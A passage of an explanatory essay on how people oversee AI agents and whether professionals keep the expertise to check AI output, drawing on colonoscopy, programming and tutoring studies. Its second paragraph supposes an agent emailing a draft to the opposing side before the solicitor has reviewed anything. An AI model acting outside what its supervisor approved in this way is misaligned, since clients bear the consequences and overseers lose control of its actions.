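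Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but its experiment with the testers supports the objection to constant approval. Anthropic offers no similar evidence that people who monitor an agent intervene in time.

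The Solicitors Regulation Authority's (SRA) August 2026 warning notice doesn't mention agents. In *Agentic AI in legal services*, Aisling O'Connell, the SRA's head of innovation policy, says that solicitors must make sure AI output is appropriately reviewed and supervised. With an agent, a solicitor could read and approve every word of the final letter without knowing that the agent had already emailed a draft to the other side.

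## Will professionals keep the skill that checking needs?

The consultant can redo the growth forecast because she spent years building forecasts by hand. A trainee who joins her firm today may have an AI assistant do that work from his first week, and in ten years he could be signing the reports.

People need expertise to find errors that they can't catch by looking something up, and they get most of that expertise by doing the work. If AI takes over the work, fewer people will be able to check it. Bainbridge made much the same argument about control-room operators in 1983. Mollick wrote on One Useful Thing that people who hand work to AI lose a chance to build "the very judgment we need" to evaluate it.

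This argument combines two claims: that experienced people will lose their skill, and that newcomers will never gain it. There is better evidence for the second.

### Experienced doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

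In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. After that, they turned the AI on or off depending on the date of the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 examinations in the three months before and 22.4% of the 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

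If the AI caused this, very experienced doctors got worse remarkably quickly. But the study had no comparison clinics that never used AI, so something else that changed that winter may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that other differences between the patients remained, and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking.

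The doctors may also have been busier after the AI was introduced. The study included 795 examinations from before the introduction and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those done with and without AI, even though it excluded the first 100 at each clinic after the introduction.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors found more while using AI, but after adjustment their results without it were about the same as at the start.

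The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and a doctor who is used to seeing growths marked for her may search the screen less. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when they had such a system. If that explains the Polish result, the doctors had picked up a bad habit rather than lost a skill, and the habit might disappear once they stopped using AI altogether.

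The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a real loss of skill, though. Its data would fit a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. These doctors also found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. This kind of skill loss is plausible but unproven, and neither colonoscopy study involved a language model.

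### Programmers and pupils learning something new

In one of the randomised experiments on newcomers, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored about 50%, roughly 15 percentage points less than those without it, and weren't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check AI output. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them alone.

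They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
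| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who left the checking to the AI learned the least and took the longest. But the groups were very small, and people chose how to use the AI, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

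Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict skill months later. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

In the Turkish high school trial where plain ChatGPT lowered pupils' scores on a later test without AI, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor built to protect learning (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*). According to Knowledge at Wharton, the tutor used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Pupils with plain ChatGPT did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, and those with the tutor did 127% better. The tutor removed most of the later harm, but its much larger gains in practice don't seem to have carried over to the test.

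A good result produced with AI is therefore weak evidence that a person has learned anything. Pupils may not notice when they haven't learned. Business Today reports that those who used AI were more confident and found the work easier.

Observational evidence from programming contests suggests that serious learners can use AI without learning more slowly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This wasn't true of users who had reached elite contests that prohibit AI. Perhaps the people who reach these contests are those who use AI to practise more rather than less.

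None of this shows that a profession is running out of competent people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data mostly show how people use skills they already have, not whether beginners are gaining them. A firm could therefore train its juniors badly for years while experienced staff kept its reports good.

### Why apprenticeship may fail

Junior staff have traditionally done dull work for low pay and learned the job in return. In a podcast interview described in The News International's *Wharton professor explains why no career is truly AI-proof*, Mollick argued that this arrangement is over. Juniors hand in AI work they can't judge. Employers see little reason to hire an intern for work AI can do, and don't want poor AI output from the interns they have.

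Senior staff have a similar reason to stop delegating to juniors. Sharda, a blogger summarising an earlier interview with Mollick, writes that they prefer a first draft from AI because a new employee needs so much explanation. Each of these choices makes sense on its own, but juniors got much of their training by doing work the firm needed anyway, so that training can disappear without anyone deciding to cut it.

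In a March 2026 survey of roughly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, cited by McKinsey, a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from. But respondents who expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year outnumbered those who expected it to reduce hiring by nearly three to one. If the larger group is right, the bigger danger is that juniors will have fewer chances to learn, rather than that firms will stop hiring them.

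### Skills that people can afford to lose

Mollick doesn't think every lost skill matters. His grandfather used a slide rule when he helped build the launchpads at Cape Canaveral. Mollick can't use one, and he has let his mental arithmetic fade.

Calculators are the best evidence for this reply. Pupils mostly kept their understanding of numbers, though teachers had feared they would lose it. Osano thinks this was because pupils learned the basics first, and because a calculator could do only the mechanical part, so they still had to decide what to calculate. Generative AI, however, offers a plausible answer at every stage, including the choice of method, and a beginner may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

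Osano concludes that people should delegate only work they can independently verify. By this rule, the consultant can safely forget how to format a chart, because she will still see when one looks wrong, but she needs to remember how to ask what caused past sales growth.

### AI as a teacher

There is good evidence that AI can also help people learn. The programming course in Taipei raised exam scores. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received ChatGPT's help with mathematics gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. Human-written hints produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance.

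*Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of training for ear, nose and throat doctors, describes a study in which trainees learned more from AI-assisted teaching adjusted to their level than from traditional teaching.

However, these systems were meant to teach, while an office assistant is meant to complete the task. Some products have a learning mode, but a junior employee on a deadline has little reason to switch it on. The studies also measured knowledge rather than the ability to find errors in someone else's work.

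### Learning to check without learning to do

Perhaps people could learn to check work that they can't do themselves. This is clearly possible for simple checks. A trainee can learn in an afternoon to open every source and add up the market shares.

Osano argues that checking demands the most competence exactly where no cheap check exists, and gives the example of a fishery. A common model says that a fish stock of size *P* changes each year by

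*rP*(1 − *P*/*K*) − *H*,

where *r* is the growth rate, *K* is the largest stock the lake can support and *H* is the catch. Natural growth is greatest when the stock is half of *K*, and then equals *rK*/4. An AI asked for the largest sustainable catch may therefore answer *rK*/4, which is correct algebra.

If *K* is 1,000 tonnes and biologists estimate *r* at 0.4, the answer is 100 tonnes a year. But if *r* is really 0.36, the stock can never grow by more than 90 tonnes a year, so a yearly catch of 100 will eventually wipe it out. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this danger. Someone who has worked through the model knows that the answer leaves no margin for error, and would recommend a smaller catch.

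The growth forecast in the heat-pump report has the same weakness, since its arithmetic is right but relies on a wrong assumption. Osano's argument is persuasive about cases like these, but it isn't based on an experiment. He accepts that nobody has proved that people must do the work by hand before they can judge it. He also accepts that AI might teach the same understanding in another way.

There is little evidence that general training in checking is enough. The doctors in Qazi's trial had all been trained and still did worse with flawed advice, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

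### Three remedies

**Doing the work first without AI.** Osano wants students to learn a kind of work before they routinely delegate it. He hasn't tested his full sequence, but some evidence from before chatbots supports it. In a study by Manu Kapur (2008), groups that struggled with hard problems without help produced worse solutions at first than groups that had help, but later did better.

Making people work without AI is difficult. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Osano's answer is to move practice into the classroom, on paper, with little or no effect on grades. The consultant's firm could have trainees build a forecast by hand in a meeting room once a month, with no client waiting for it.

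Occasional work without AI may not be enough for experienced staff to keep their skills. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their results in those examinations still fell.

**Practising on planted errors.** Osano suggests giving students wrong AI answers to criticise, and letting them delegate a kind of work only once they can do this well. He hasn't tested this either, but Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested something similar. They trained volunteers to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could make them. Some volunteers still followed a wrong diagnosis.

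This is encouraging evidence that experiencing errors works better than a warning. The approach is also easy to try. The consultant could change three figures and delete one important risk from an old report, then see what a trainee finds. But the trainee can learn to look for a missing subsidy only if somebody explains why it matters, so an experienced person needs to go through the answers with him.

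Mollick thinks that either universities will have to take over much of the training or firms will have to treat mentoring as real work, even though it makes their senior staff less productive. He reports no trial of this proposal. The proposal would address the cause of the problem most directly, because firms would no longer depend on dull tasks to train people.

A firm that pays to train a junior may not get the benefit, since a well-trained junior can leave for a competitor. Medicine partly avoids this problem because others share the cost. In the United States, for example, the government pays hospitals billions of dollars a year towards training junior doctors. Consulting firms have no such arrangement, so a partner who gives up a day of client work each week to teach a trainee has to justify the lost income to the other partners.
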